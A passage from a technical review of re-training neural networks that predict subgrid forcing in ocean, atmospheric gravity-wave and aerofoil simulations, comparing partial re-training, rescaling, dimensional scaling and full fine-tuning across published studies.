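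With this correction, the base network's predictions in Case 1 were about half as strong as they should have been at both levels, and the best constant to multiply them by was about 1.8. No network with the same correlation can have a lower error than the rescaled predictions. If the predictions were too weak by about the same factor in every snapshot, one constant per level would therefore have closed the whole gap in error in Case 1. It would also have closed nearly all of the gap at the upper level in Cases 2 and 3, where the base network's correlation was only 0.002 to 0.003 lower than the target-trained network's.

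Re-training has a clear advantage over rescaling only in the lower level of the two flows with jets. There, rescaling by the best constant would close about a fifth of the gap in error in Case 2 and a bit more than a third in Case 3, while re-training layer 2 with 2% of the data closed more than 80% in both.

Because the last layer is linear, multiplying its weights and biases by 1.8 multiplies the predictions by 1.8. Re-training only the last layer could therefore also have fixed the error in Case 1. It is less certain that this would have corrected the spectrum, because a single constant does so only if the predictions are too weak by the same factor at every scale.

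### Weak activations and their correction

To find where in the network the weak predictions arose, Darman and colleagues ran the base network on inputs from each target flow and averaged each layer's activation spectra over its channels and over the north–south direction. The averaged spectra were lower than those for Case 0 inputs in every hidden layer, and the shortfall continued to the output.

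Re-training layer 2 raised its activation spectrum above that of the base network. The rise was sometimes slight at layer 2, but it carried through the frozen layers and brought the output spectrum closer to the true one. The comparison is fair because the two networks received the same inputs and differed only in layer 2.

The comparison with Case 0 is weaker evidence because the inputs also differ. A slower flow should produce weaker activations and a weaker subgrid forcing, so activations below those of Case 0 are not necessarily too low. A network trained on the target data cannot be used to determine the correct level either, because its hidden layers can be on a different scale. There is a true spectrum to compare with only at the output.

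A slight rise in the activations at layer 2 can have a large effect later on because layers subtract as well as add. Suppose a channel in layer 3 subtracts an activation of 9 from one of 10, which gives 1. If re-training raises the 10 to 11, the average of the two activations rises by about 5%, but their difference doubles. A bias of −9 would have the same effect as subtracting the second activation. Which channels of layer 2 become stronger can therefore matter more than how much the average rises.

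Weak activations may explain weak predictions, but they can't fully explain the failure at the lower level of the jets, where the predicted pattern was also wrong. Two maps with the same spectrum can be uncorrelated, so the activation spectra don't show how re-training corrected the pattern.

One could separate the two effects by multiplying all the layer 2 activations in the base network by a constant, without re-training, chosen to give the output the right strength. If the correlation in Case 2 stayed near 0.63, raising the activations alone would not produce the improvement, which would depend on how re-training had changed individual kernels.

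### Stronger kernels and larger scales

In layer 2, the kernels that kept the same dominant wavenumber became stronger on average, with a mean amplitude ratio above 1 in all three target flows. This fits the rise in the activation spectrum. Many of the other kernels now peak at a lower wavenumber, so they respond most to larger scales than before.

Darman and colleagues link the move to larger scales to the activation spectra, which are highest at low wavenumbers. A kernel that passes more of the large scales therefore passes more of the signal. In their view, the network adapts by capturing the dominant large-scale structure of the new flow.

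This resembles the new low-pass filters in the turbulence study. But Subel and colleagues looked at only the four most-changed kernels, whereas the ocean results are averages and counts over large groups of kernels. It is unclear whether a few kernels account for most of the change in the ocean networks too.

Chance could produce part of the shift to larger scales. Most kernels of layer 2 were low-pass or high-pass filters, so their dominant wavenumbers were concentrated at the two ends of the range. A dominant wavenumber at either end can only move towards the other. If those of the high-pass filters were less stable than those of the low-pass filters, random changes to the weights would also shift the average towards larger scales.

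All three transfers started from Case 0, so they don't show whether the shift depends on the direction of transfer. Adapting a network from jets to eddies would test this. If the kernels again moved towards larger scales, the shift would probably be a general feature of re-training layer 2 rather than a response to what is different about jets.

Gabor filters remained less common than the other types after re-training and had no dominant orientation. This is surprising because jets run east to west, so re-training might have added filters with a matching orientation.

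### Online results

In the online test, the base and adapted networks each ran inside 10-year coarse simulations. Darman and colleagues compared the kinetic energy spectra and the upper-level distributions of potential vorticity from these runs with those of the smoothed fine simulation.

| | Base network's correlation gap at the lower level (offline) | Effect of re-training on the energy spectrum (online) |
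| --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | None | Better at small scales |
| Case 2 | 0.29 | No difference |
| Case 3 | 0.13 | Better at large and small scales |

Re-training made no difference to the energy spectrum in Case 2, the flow with the largest offline gap. Every simulation with a network did equally well on the spectrum, and better than a simulation without one. Re-training did improve the tails of the potential vorticity distribution, which represent rare, extreme values. It also improved the energy spectrum in Case 1, where the correlation had shown no gap.

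Part of the reason may be the solver's own damping, which Darman and colleagues say can hide the benefit of re-training. After every time step, the solver weakens the smallest scales to keep the simulation stable. On the coarse grid, which resolves wavenumbers up to 32, the published damping formula starts to act at about wavenumber 21. At wavenumber 24 it removes a fifth of a wave's amplitude every hour, which leaves less than 1% after a day. The damping therefore quickly removes whatever a network adds at those scales, correct or not.

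The middle of the distribution of potential vorticity also left little to improve. Even the simulation without a network reproduced it well.

Damping alone doesn't explain why Case 2 differs from the other two, since the solver damps all three. The lower level, where the base network was worst, may have little influence on the energy spectrum in that flow. A simulation that combined the adapted network's forcing at one level with the base network's forcing at the other would show which level matters.

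### Comparisons missing from the ocean study

Darman and colleagues re-trained only layer 2 and did not try other layers, full fine-tuning, or training from scratch on the same 2% or 10% of the target data. Their results show that re-training layer 2 can work well in a second kind of flow, but not that layer 2 is the best layer to re-train there or that freezing the other layers helps.

Training from scratch would be an especially useful comparison because these samples are not very small. The 10% sample has 4,000 snapshots, each with two output maps of 64 by 64 points, which gives 32.8 million values to predict. Subel and colleagues trained a whole network from random weights on 2,000 snapshots with the same total number of values. The 2% sample has 6.6 million values, twice as many as their target sample of 200 snapshots.

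Such counts are only a rough guide, but a network trained from scratch on 10% of the data might do about as well as the adapted one. This seems less likely with 2%, but one can't rule it out without trying.

### Rescaling inputs and outputs with dimensional analysis

One possible reason that predictions have the right pattern but the wrong strength is that the subgrid forcing grows faster with velocity than the network's output does. Most of the forcing comes from products of velocities and quantities proportional to velocity, so doubling all velocities roughly quadruples it. A ReLU network without biases only doubles its output when its inputs double. In a flow twice as fast as the one it was trained on, it would predict the right pattern at half the right strength.

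Biases allow a network to approximate the correct curve over the range of speeds in its training data, but usually not far outside it. It is unknown whether this explains the weak predictions in Case 1. That explanation would require the flow in Case 1 to be faster than in Case 0, and the low activations may suggest that it is slower.

Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2025), in *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models*, build the correct dependence on scale into the network. Their network predicts the momentum flux T, the transport of momentum by unresolved eddies, which has units of m²/s². Its inputs are velocity gradients, in units of 1/s, and the grid spacing Δ, in metres. A formula for T must remain valid when we measure lengths in kilometres instead of metres, or times in hours instead of seconds. This leads to the form

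T = Δ² ‖X‖² · N(X/‖X‖)

X is a list of 27 velocity gradients, three at each of nine neighbouring grid points, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The inputs to the neural network N always lie between −1 and 1, however fast the flow is. If all gradients double, T quadruples, and if the grid spacing halves, T falls to a quarter. The network has to learn only how T depends on the pattern of the gradients.

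The general method is to find the inputs that matter for the prediction, combine inputs and outputs into quantities without units, and then check that an established formula for the same effect is a special case of the result. This check avoids scalings that would exclude a formula known to work. For example, the form above includes the Smagorinsky formula, which meteorologists have used since the 1960s.

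To test the method, Perezhogin and colleagues trained two networks on data from a global climate model, at a depth of 5 m and a coarse grid spacing of 0.9 degrees. One network used the scaling above, and the other, the baseline, divided its inputs and outputs by fixed constants, as is common. They then tested both on a finer grid of 0.4 degrees without re-training.

| | Correlation, 0.9° | R², 0.9° | Correlation, 0.4° (unseen) | R², 0.4° (unseen) |
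| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed constants | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | −2.71 |
| Dimensional scaling | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. On the finer grid, the baseline still predicted the pattern fairly well, but its predictions were far too strong.

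With some target data, one could correct the baseline by multiplying its output by one constant and adding another. The best R² after such a correction is the square of the correlation, or 0.72. The scaled network reached 0.87 with no target data. It was able to do better because its scaling changes from place to place with the grid spacing and the local gradients.

Scaling also helped on coarser grids and at greater depths, where the gradients and the forcing are about ten times smaller than near the surface. The baseline did well there too once its training data included those grids and depths. Dimensional scaling therefore partly substitutes for more varied training data, and re-training adds some of that data afterwards.

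Dimensional scaling can correct differences in size, but it can't help if the same scaled inputs require different outputs in two systems. In the two-level ocean, the target flows differ from the base flow in quantities such as the deformation radius and the drag, and the velocities at a few grid points don't fully determine these. The wrong pattern at the lower level of the jets may be an error of this kind. A version of the formula for that network would be

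forcing = (‖u‖²/Δ²) · N(u/‖u‖)

where u is the list of input velocities. It might fix the strength of the predictions in Case 1 and at the upper level, and leave re-training to correct the pattern in the jets. Neither study compared the two methods on the same flows or combined them.

### When one factor is not enough

Ocean modellers already rescale a network's output when they move the network to a new model. Kamm, Perezhogin and colleagues, in *Assessing Data-Driven Eddy-Parameterizations in an Atlantic Sector Model*, did this with an earlier ocean network that takes velocities as input but not the grid spacing. Without rescaling, the network added hardly any energy to their simulated Atlantic. Multiplying its output by 6 brought the total kinetic energy to the right level.

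However, there was too much energy at low latitudes and too little at high latitudes. This model's grid spacing near the poles is only about a third of that at the equator. The network outputs an acceleration, in m/s², and by dimensional analysis an acceleration calculated from velocities must be proportional to velocity² divided by the grid spacing. For the same velocities, the forcing should therefore be about three times as strong near the poles as at the equator, but a network that receives only velocities predicts the same value in both places.

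Kamm and colleagues also tested an equation found by machine learning that includes the grid spacing. After they adjusted its overall strength in the same way, it reproduced the energy and the large-scale circulation much better than the network did. The equation also differs from the network in other ways, so the grid spacing may not be the only reason it did better.

Depth causes a similar problem. The network had learned only from surface data, and in the Atlantic simulation it produced too little energy near the surface and too much below. *Implementation and Evaluation of a Machine Learned Mesoscale Eddy Parameterization* (2023) reports a related result from another ocean model, where the same network's outputs needed tuning at various depths.

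Networks whose inputs have no units can also fail to generalise. In *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy* (2026), networks trained on some ocean regions worked in certain unseen regions and failed in others. One network generalised to a region with a jet only after one input was removed, the ratio of the water's spin to the local effect of the planet's rotation. This ratio has no units, but its range can vary from region to region. The scaled gradients in the momentum network have a fixed range, which avoids this particular problem.

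The online evidence for dimensional scaling is less direct than the offline evidence. For their simulations, Perezhogin and colleagues trained a smaller network on all the available grids and depths, so these runs did not test it on unseen ones, although they used a different ocean model from the one that supplied the training data. In an idealised ocean with a quarter-degree grid, the network reduced the error in the depth of the boundaries between water layers from 42 m to 21 m, averaged over four cross-sections. An established formula without machine learning reduced it to 23 m. To keep this simulation stable, the researchers had to weaken the network's output where the flow was strongly deformed.

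In a realistic global ocean model, the network and an established formula had very similar effects. Both increased the kinetic energy, as intended, but also moved the average temperature and the strength of two major currents further from observations. Perezhogin and colleagues suspect that errors elsewhere in the model had previously compensated for the missing eddies.

They also repeated the training from different random weights. The offline R² barely changed, but in simulations of a simpler ocean basin, the size of the network's effect on the average currents varied by up to 50%. If the networks for eddies and jets are as sensitive, chance could explain some of the online differences between one base network and one adapted network.

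## Gravity waves in a warmer climate

A network that predicts subgrid forcing in a climate model has to keep working as the climate warms, so the future climate is also a target system. Researchers have tested re-training for this purpose on atmospheric gravity waves. These waves form when a mountain, a thunderstorm or a weather front pushes air upwards. The lifted air is heavier than the air around it, so gravity pulls it back down. It overshoots, and the oscillation spreads sideways and upwards as a wave.

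Gravity waves carry momentum. As a wave loses strength, it pushes the wind towards its own speed, most strongly near the height where the two speeds match and the wave breaks. Meteorologists call this force drag, although it sometimes speeds the wind up. Drag helps drive the quasi-biennial oscillation, in which the wind high above the tropics switches from eastward to westward and back about every 28 months.

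Gravity waves are tens to thousands of kilometres long, so a climate model with a grid spacing of about 100 km misses many of them and estimates their drag with a scheme of simplified formulas. According to *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Gravity Wave Parameterization*, such schemes launch a set of waves in the lower atmosphere, let them rise until they dissipate or break, and apply the drag there.

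### Imitating the schemes of a climate model

In *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Transfer Learning in Data-Driven Parameterizations* (2024), Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues trained networks to imitate the drag schemes of the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model (WACCM). WACCM has separate schemes for waves from convection (rising air, as in thunderstorms), fronts and mountains, and they trained one network for each.

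The networks are fully connected, with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons and about three million weights and biases. The input describes one column of air, including the wind and temperature at 70 heights and the source of the waves, such as heating from convection. The output is the east–west and north–south drag at each height.

The base system is a ten-year simulation of the pre-industrial climate, and Sun and colleagues used six of those years for training. The target system is a ten-year simulation with four times as much carbon dioxide and a sea surface 4 °C warmer. They re-trained only the first hidden layer, using 30 consecutive days from the warmer climate.

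Those 30 days are 1.4% of six years, but the re-training sample may have been a larger fraction of the original sample. Sun and colleagues had thinned the six years to 2,000 snapshots at each grid point, and a month of three-hourly output contains 240. If they used the whole month, it was about 12% of the size of the thinned sample. Simulating 30 days still takes only about 1.4% of the computing time needed to simulate six years.

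The table gives R² for the base and adapted networks.

| | Pre-industrial climate | Warmer climate, base network | Warmer climate, adapted network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convection, all drag values | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Convection, strongest 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Fronts, all drag values | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| Mountains, all drag values | 0.80 | – | – |

Sun and colleagues did not train a network on plentiful data from the warmer climate, so we can only estimate the generalisation gap. If such a network scored as well there as the base network does in its own climate, re-training closed about 86% of the gap for convective waves, but only 42% for the strongest drag. They also give no scores for full fine-tuning or for a network trained from scratch on the month of data used for re-training. They write that a month is too little for training from scratch. That may well be true,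 but the month contains 13 million columns of air, and the claim would be easy to check.

Mountain waves were the hardest to imitate even in the pre-industrial climate. Strong drag occurs at only a few places, and about 97.5% of the columns over land had almost none. The first network mostly predicted values near zero and had an R² of 0.29. Training on similar numbers of columns with strong and weak drag raised this to 0.80. Sun and colleagues did not report how this network performs in the warmer climate, so it is unknown whether it loses accuracy there.

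### Why frontal waves had almost no gap

The R² for frontal waves fell by only 0.02 in the warmer climate, so re-training has almost nothing to correct. The formulas that give the correct outputs are the same in both climates, so a network can fail only where warming produces inputs unlike its training data.

To find such inputs, Sun and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a point lies from the mean, accounting for correlations between variables. They averaged this distance over the points more than three standard deviations from the mean, then divided the average for the warmer climate by the average for the pre-industrial climate.

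| Ratio of distances | East–west wind | Temperature | Source of the waves | East–west drag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convection | 1.03 | 1.19 | 3.62 | 1.42 |
| Fronts | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

The extremes of convective heating moved much further out, while the source of frontal waves barely changed. This explains well why only the convective network failed. However, temperature shifted more for the frontal network than for the convective one, apparently with little harm. A shift matters only in inputs that strongly affect the drag, and the distance alone doesn't identify those inputs.

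The ratios for the inputs require no drag data from the target system, so one could compute them before deciding whether to re-train. They would not show a change in how drag depends on the inputs. That relationship can't change when both climates share the same formulas, but it could in other transfers.

A network's estimate of its uncertainty is a less reliable warning. Sun and colleagues tested three kinds of network that produce a range of predictions for each input. In the pre-industrial climate, a wide range usually meant a large error. In the warmer climate, two of the three were overconfident about convective waves. The third, a variational autoencoder, which compresses its inputs into a few random variables, was better at signalling unfamiliar inputs.

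One can also choose inputs that shift less as the climate warms. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) tests a convection network in a warmer climate and examines the effect of replacing absolute humidity with relative humidity. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so absolute humidity rises beyond its old range, while relative humidity changes much less.

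### Comparing layers

Sun and colleagues tried re-training each hidden layer of the convective network, and the first gave the best results, as in the turbulence study. Re-training the last layer helped only marginally. They published no scores for these comparisons, so it isn't clear how much better the first layer was.

This result agrees only loosely with the turbulence study. In both cases a layer near the input did best, but the two layers are not equivalent. The first hidden layer of the WACCM network receives the raw inputs, so it corresponds to layer 1 of the turbulence network, which Subel and colleagues never re-trained, rather than to layer 2.

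Sun and colleagues point out that the first layer transforms the inputs directly. It can change how strongly the convective heating affects the later layers, which makes it a natural place to correct a shift in heating. But shrinking the new heating values to the old range would not be enough, because the predicted drag would then stay in its old range, and the true drag is stronger in the warmer climate.

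Comparing the layer's weights before and after re-training might show what it did instead. Each neuron in the layer has 70 weights for the heating, arranged by height, so the comparison would show whether the layer had changed its response to the total heating or to how the heating varies with height.

Re-training the first two layers together did no better than re-training the first alone. Sun and colleagues conclude that the number of re-trained neurons is not the main reason re-training some layers works better than re-training others. The first layer has only slightly more weights than each of the other hidden layers, which supports this conclusion. The two-layer result also suggests that freezing the second layer did not limit the adapted network's performance.

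### Re-training for rare events

Strong convective drag is rare. Only 7.6% of columns have any convective drag, and the strongest events contribute a large share of the total. A network can get a low average error by predicting the many weak values well and underestimating the few strong ones. In a simulation, such errors could make the winds wrong or even unstable.

Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the re-training with a weighted loss:

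loss = average over columns of ‖W · (prediction − truth)‖²

W = 1 / (frequency of columns with a similar maximum drag)

They sorted the columns into 20 bins by maximum drag to estimate the frequencies. Because W is squared, a column whose maximum drag is 50 times rarer than another's counts 2,500 times as much.

With the same month of data and the same re-trained layer, the weighted loss raised R² for the strongest 0.1% from 0.51 to 0.68. The base network scored 0.72 in its own climate, but this is a slightly lenient benchmark, because adding the weighted loss to the original training raised that score to 0.77. Measured against 0.77, re-training closed 78% of the gap for strong drag.

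Sun and colleagues attribute the poor score of 0.51 to the small number of strong events in a single month, but the ordinary loss also made too little use of those events, since weighting raised the score to 0.68 with the same month of data. The weighting may slightly reduce overall accuracy, as it lowered the R² over all drag values from 0.931 to 0.925 in the pre-industrial climate.

### Re-training inside a simulation

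All these scores come from offline tests. Sun and colleagues had not yet run their networks inside WACCM, partly because it is hard to connect deep networks to a complex climate model efficiently. Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander (2023), in *Explainable Offline-Online Training of Neural Networks for Parameterizations*, which appeared in *Geophysical Research Letters* in 2024, used a model simple enough to make online tests cheap. It simulates only the wind u at 37 heights above the tropics:

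∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂z² + G(u) + random forcing

The first term on the right smooths the wind over height z, and G is the drag from two waves that travel at 30 m/s, one east and one west. Together they produce a quasi-biennial oscillation with a 28-month period. The network that predicts G has 12 convolutional layers with kernels of five weights, and about 11,600 weights and biases in total.

The network produced a realistic oscillation for 1,000 simulated years when it was trained on 100 years of data. When it was trained on 18 consecutive months, less than one full cycle, the oscillation became unrealistic after the first few cycles. The 18-month network's overall offline R² (here the squared correlation) was still 0.90, but for the strongest 1% of drag values it was only 0.14, compared with 0.99 for the 100-year network.

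Pahlavan and colleagues then re-trained layers 2 and 11, the first and last hidden layers, without any further drag data. They used 85 statistics of the wind from a 10-year stretch of the true simulation, and a method called ensemble Kalman inversion:

1. Make 200 copies of the network with slightly different weights in the chosen layers.
2. Run the wind model for 15 years with each copy and calculate the same 85 statistics.
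3. Use the differences between the copies to estimate which changes in the weights bring the statistics closer to the true ones, and adjust the weights accordingly.
4. Repeat, ten times in all.

Re-training these two layers restored a realistic oscillation and worked as well as re-training every layer. The wind distribution came close to the true one. The drag distribution improved less and remained wrong for the rarest, strongest values, which the wind statistics hardly constrain. The starting weights were essential, because more than 95% of the simulations failed at each step when the method started from random weights.

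The choice of statistics also mattered, because matching only the period and strength of the oscillation allowed false solutions, including one in which the wind pattern moved upwards instead of downwards.

After re-training, the numbers of low-pass, high-pass and band-pass kernels in layers 2 and 11 moved closer to those in the network trained on 100 years of data, which fits the improvement. Pahlavan and colleagues suggest that low-pass kernels capture the effect of the whole wind profile below a given height, and high-pass kernels the effect of the local wind. This is only weak evidence, because short kernels with random weights also tend to peak at the largest or smallest scale. A count of the kernel types in an untrained network would be a useful baseline.

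The base and target systems in this experiment were the same, so re-training corrected a shortage of data rather than a change of climate. Better-chosen data also solved the problem without re-training. When Pahlavan and colleagues trained the network on 72 separate weeks, each a month apart, R² for the strongest 1% rose from 0.14 to 0.70 and the oscillation was accurate. The 30 consecutive days from the warmer WACCM climate have a similar weakness, because they cover one season and only a small part of the oscillation. Thirty days taken from many short simulations with different starting conditions might have worked better.

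The online method also requires a lot of computation. It used 200 × 15 × 10 = 30,000 simulated years, which is easy to run with a model of 37 numbers but infeasible with a full climate model.

Re-training cannot fix some online failures. *On the importance of learning non-local dynamics for stable data-driven climate modeling* (Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander, 2024) reports that convolutional networks with an offline R² of about 0.99 still produced unstable oscillations if each output depended on too few heights. The drag at the top depends on the winds at all heights below, and re-training the weights does not give an output access to winds it never receives. Networks therefore need online testing even when their offline scores are excellent. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, where they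 used physical constraints and repeated tests inside the climate model to keep a learned cloud scheme stable for a simulated decade.

### What simulated future data can show

In the WACCM experiment, the correct answers for the warmer climate came from WACCM's own formulas. The results show that a network can learn those formulas over a wider range of inputs from one month of data, but not that the formulas are accurate for a warmer atmosphere. Any error in how WACCM links convection to gravity waves passes into the base network and then into the adapted one.

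The preprint *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations* (2023) states that re-training enabled extrapolation to the warmer climate. The published version states that re-training improved performance there, which is more accurate because the adapted network had already trained on data from the warmer climate, so its score does not test extrapolation.

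This task didn't strictly require re-training, because the formulas can generate as many correct answers as needed for any input. The experiment was practice for re-training networks that learn from simulations fine enough to resolve the waves. For those networks, Sun and colleagues envisage one long simulation of the present climate and many short ones of possible future climates.

Later work has moved towards such data, but mostly for the present climate. *Finetuning AI Foundation Models to Develop Subgrid-Scale Parameterizations* (2025) adapts Prithvi, a large pre-trained network, to predict the gravity waves in a reanalysis, which combines past observations with a weather model. This avoids copying the errors of an existing scheme, although the reanalysis contains only some of the waves. *Interpretable Neural Networks to Predict Momentum Fluxes of Orographic Gravity Waves* (2026) describes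 networks trained for mountain waves. The researchers are investigating transfer learning to adapt these networks to another climate model and run them there.

Real data can expose a bad transfer when the target is the present atmosphere. In *Using Explainable AI and Transfer Learning to Understand and Predict the Maintenance*, for example, Zhang, Finkel and colleagues (2024) adapted a network trained on an idealised model to reanalysis data, to predict how long stalled weather patterns over the Atlantic last. For a future climate, the closest substitute is to re-train a network on one model's simulation of the future and test it on another's. Warming shortens the period of the quasi-biennial oscillation in WACCM, but the response differs between climate models, so a network adapted to one simulated future could fail in another.

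## Aerofoils: when re-training a small part is not enough

The studies that re-trained one layer of a turbulence, ocean or climate network did not report scores for full fine-tuning on the same target data. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares full fine-tuning with three partial methods for the flow of air around aerofoils, the cross-sections of wings. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than all three, and the partial method that changed the fewest weights did no better than training from scratch.

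### What the network predicts

The aerofoil network is a surrogate, meaning that it replaces an entire simulation, whereas the turbulence network supplied one missing term. Its inputs are a grid of points wrapped around the aerofoil and three flight conditions: the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), the angle at which the aerofoil meets the air, and the Reynolds number. It predicts the velocity, the local Mach number and the pressure at every grid point. Adding up the pressure over the surface gives the lift coefficient, a unitless measure of lift. All aerofoil errors below are mean absolute errors in this coefficient.

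The network is a U-Net, a convolutional network with 22.2 million weights. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the maps step by step, and its second half, the decoder, enlarges them again.

The data come from a public collection that Kanchi, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025) describe in *UniFoil*. Each simulation solves equations for the time-averaged flow, and a standard turbulence model estimates the effect of the fluctuations. The air next to a wing often starts smooth and becomes turbulent further back, as small disturbances grow. The base system consists of 254,909 simulations of conventional aerofoils that leave out this transition, so the flow is turbulent from the front edge onwards.

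Both target systems use a different family of aerofoils, shaped to keep the airflow smooth over much of the surface. In one target, the simulations still assume turbulence from the front edge, so the main change is the shape, though the grid also has 304 points around the aerofoil instead of 292. The other target adds a transition model, which predicts where the flow becomes turbulent. No simulations combine conventional aerofoils with the transition model, so the study can't measure the effect of changing only the physics.

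The flight conditions cover the same ranges in all three systems, and the test aerofoils never appear in training. On unseen conventional aerofoils, the base network had an error of 0.027. On the targets, its error was 0.50 for new shapes and 0.33 for new shapes with transition. The average size of the lift coefficient on these targets was only 0.56 and 0.35, respectively, so the base network did hardly better than always predicting zero.

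### How many simulations pretraining saves

The fraction of the generalisation gap closed is almost useless as a measure when the base network is this poor. Full fine-tuning on 1,000 simulations of new shapes closed 98% of the gap, but training from scratch on the same simulations closed 94%.

Pochinapeddi and colleagues instead report how many target simulations pretraining saves. Full fine-tuning on 1,000 simulations of new shapes reached an error of 0.0377. A network trained from scratch would need about 3,250 simulations, or 3.25 times as many, to match that.

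The gain depends on how one distributes the 1,000 simulations across aerofoils and flight conditions. The "depth" allocation covers roughly 80 aerofoils, each at about 13 flight conditions. The "breadth" allocation covers 851 aerofoils, most of them at only one flight condition.

| Gain from pretraining | New shapes | New shapes with transition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 simulations, depth | 3.3 | 2.6 |
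| 1,000 simulations, breadth | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 simulations, depth | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 simulations, depth | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Using more aerofoils gave lower errors on both targets than using more flight conditions for each aerofoil. Pochinapeddi and colleagues suggest that the base network has already learned how the flow responds to speed and angle, so adding new shapes helps more. That fits the larger gain on the target with new shapes alone. On the target with transition, the gain barely changed, and its ranges over three random draws of the target data overlapped. More flight conditions for each aerofoil still help if there is enough computing time to simulate them. With 10,000 simulations of 777 aerofoils, the error on new shapes was 15% lower than with 1,000 simulations of 851 aerofoils.

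The gains are approximate. No networks were trained from scratch with sample sizes between 1,000 and 5,000, so the figure of 3,250 is an interpolation. Other ways of drawing the curve give gains from 2.8 to 4.8 for new shapes and from 2.2 to 3.6 with transition. The gain was larger for new shapes alone each time, but by the study's estimate, a repeat could find almost no difference between the two targets.

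At 5,000 simulations the order reverses. On new shapes, training from scratch catches up quickly, and with all 36,412 simulations it comes within 0.0004 of the adapted network. With transition, the adapted network keeps an advantage of 0.0013 even with all the data. The measure also favours the harder target at large sample sizes, because once the error falls slowly, making up even a small advantage takes many more simulations.

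A bigger shift can remove the benefit of pretraining. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) adapted five car aerodynamics networks to four datasets that differed from the base system in shape, simulation software, turbulence model and flow conditions. Full fine-tuning beat training from scratch in fewer than half of the comparisons. For example, with ten simulations of a sport utility vehicle (SUV), one network had a pressure error of 0.081 after fine-tuning and 0.067 when trained from scratch.

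### How much of the aerofoil network to re-train

Pochinapeddi and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with three partial methods, each time on 1,000 target simulations.

The smallest method re-trains only the normalisation layers and the output layer, about 11,000 weights or 0.05% of the network. A normalisation layer brings activations to a standard average and spread, then multiplies each channel by one trainable number and adds another. Re-training these numbers makes channels stronger or weaker but leaves the hidden layers' kernels unchanged.

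Another method freezes all the original weights and adds adapters, small convolutional modules that run alongside the frozen layers and increase the number of weights by 5%. The last partial method re-trains the decoder, which holds 35% of the weights.

| Lift error | New shapes, breadth | New shapes, depth | With transition, breadth | With transition, depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 0.0453 | 0.0537 | 0.0528 | 0.0605 |
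| Normalisation and output (0.05%) | 0.0478 | 0.0566 | 0.0602 | 0.0602 |
| Adapters (5% added) | 0.0353 | 0.0412 | 0.0464 | 0.0487 |
| Decoder (35%) | 0.0358 | 0.0399 | 0.0479 | 0.0493 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0329 | 0.0387 | 0.0421 | 0.0478 |

Re-training only the normalisation and output weights was worse than training from scratch in three columns and equal to it in the fourth. Pochinapeddi and colleagues conclude that recalibrating the output isn't enough. That holds if the aim is to beat training from scratch, but for new shapes under depth, re-training these few weights still cut the base network's error by 89%, from 0.495 to 0.057. Most of the original error was therefore easy to correct, and some of it may have come from the change of grid. However, 1,000 simulations are also enough to train a fairly good network from scratch.

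The from-scratch networks in the table also had lucky starting weights, at least under depth. With three different sets of starting weights, the error on new shapes ranged from 0.0537 to 0.0676 and averaged 0.0598, slightly worse than re-training normalisation and output. The two methods are best treated as about equal under depth, and both are clearly worse than full fine-tuning.

Adapters did much better. On new shapes under depth, they achieved 83% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over training from scratch. The same adapters on a frozen network with random weights gave an error of 0.1117, more than twice that of training from scratch, so the improvement depended on what the frozen layers had learned.

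It is unclear whether new physics makes freezing the original weights a greater disadvantage. Adding transition widened the margin between adapters and full fine-tuning from 0.0024 to 0.0043 under breadth, but narrowed it from 0.0025 to 0.0009 under depth. Each figure comes from a single draw of the target data, and Pochinapeddi and colleagues infer no trend from them.

Random variation could easily explain the disagreement. Three runs of full fine-tuning under depth with transition gave errors from 0.0436 to 0.0478, a spread about as large as the widest margin. The table contains the worst of those runs. Using their average instead widens the margin for that condition from 0.0009 to 0.0036, although the adapters had only one run. Full fine-tuning came first in all four columns, which is better evidence than the size of any one margin.

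### Differences from the one-layer successes

The turbulence and aerofoil studies differ in the number and position of the re-trained weights, the amount of target data and the kind of shift. The aerofoil study doesn't fully isolate the effect of any of these on partial re-training.

Re-training layer 2 of the turbulence network freed about nine times as many weights as re-training normalisation and output. But the number of trainable weights can't fully explain the results, because adapters did about as well as re-training the decoder while using a seventh as many. The position of the trainable weights also differed, since adapters act on the encoder and re-training the decoder leaves it unchanged. Pochinapeddi and colleagues did not re-train a single shallow layer, or the encoder alone, so the method that worked for turbulence remains untested on aerofoils.

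The aerofoil sample was also far larger, with about 102 million values to predict across its 1,000 simulations, roughly 30 times as many as in the 200 turbulence snapshots. More data favours re-training more weights, just as it favours fitting more coefficients in linear regression. With only 50 simulations, freezing layers might do better than full fine-tuning, but the comparison of methods covers only one sample size.

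The kind of shift also matters, because the re-trained weights have to be able to correct it. The study varies the shift and shows how the gain from full fine-tuning depends on both the shift and the sample size. For partial re-training, the effect of the shift is unclear because the margins conflict.

### Car shapes with 20 simulations

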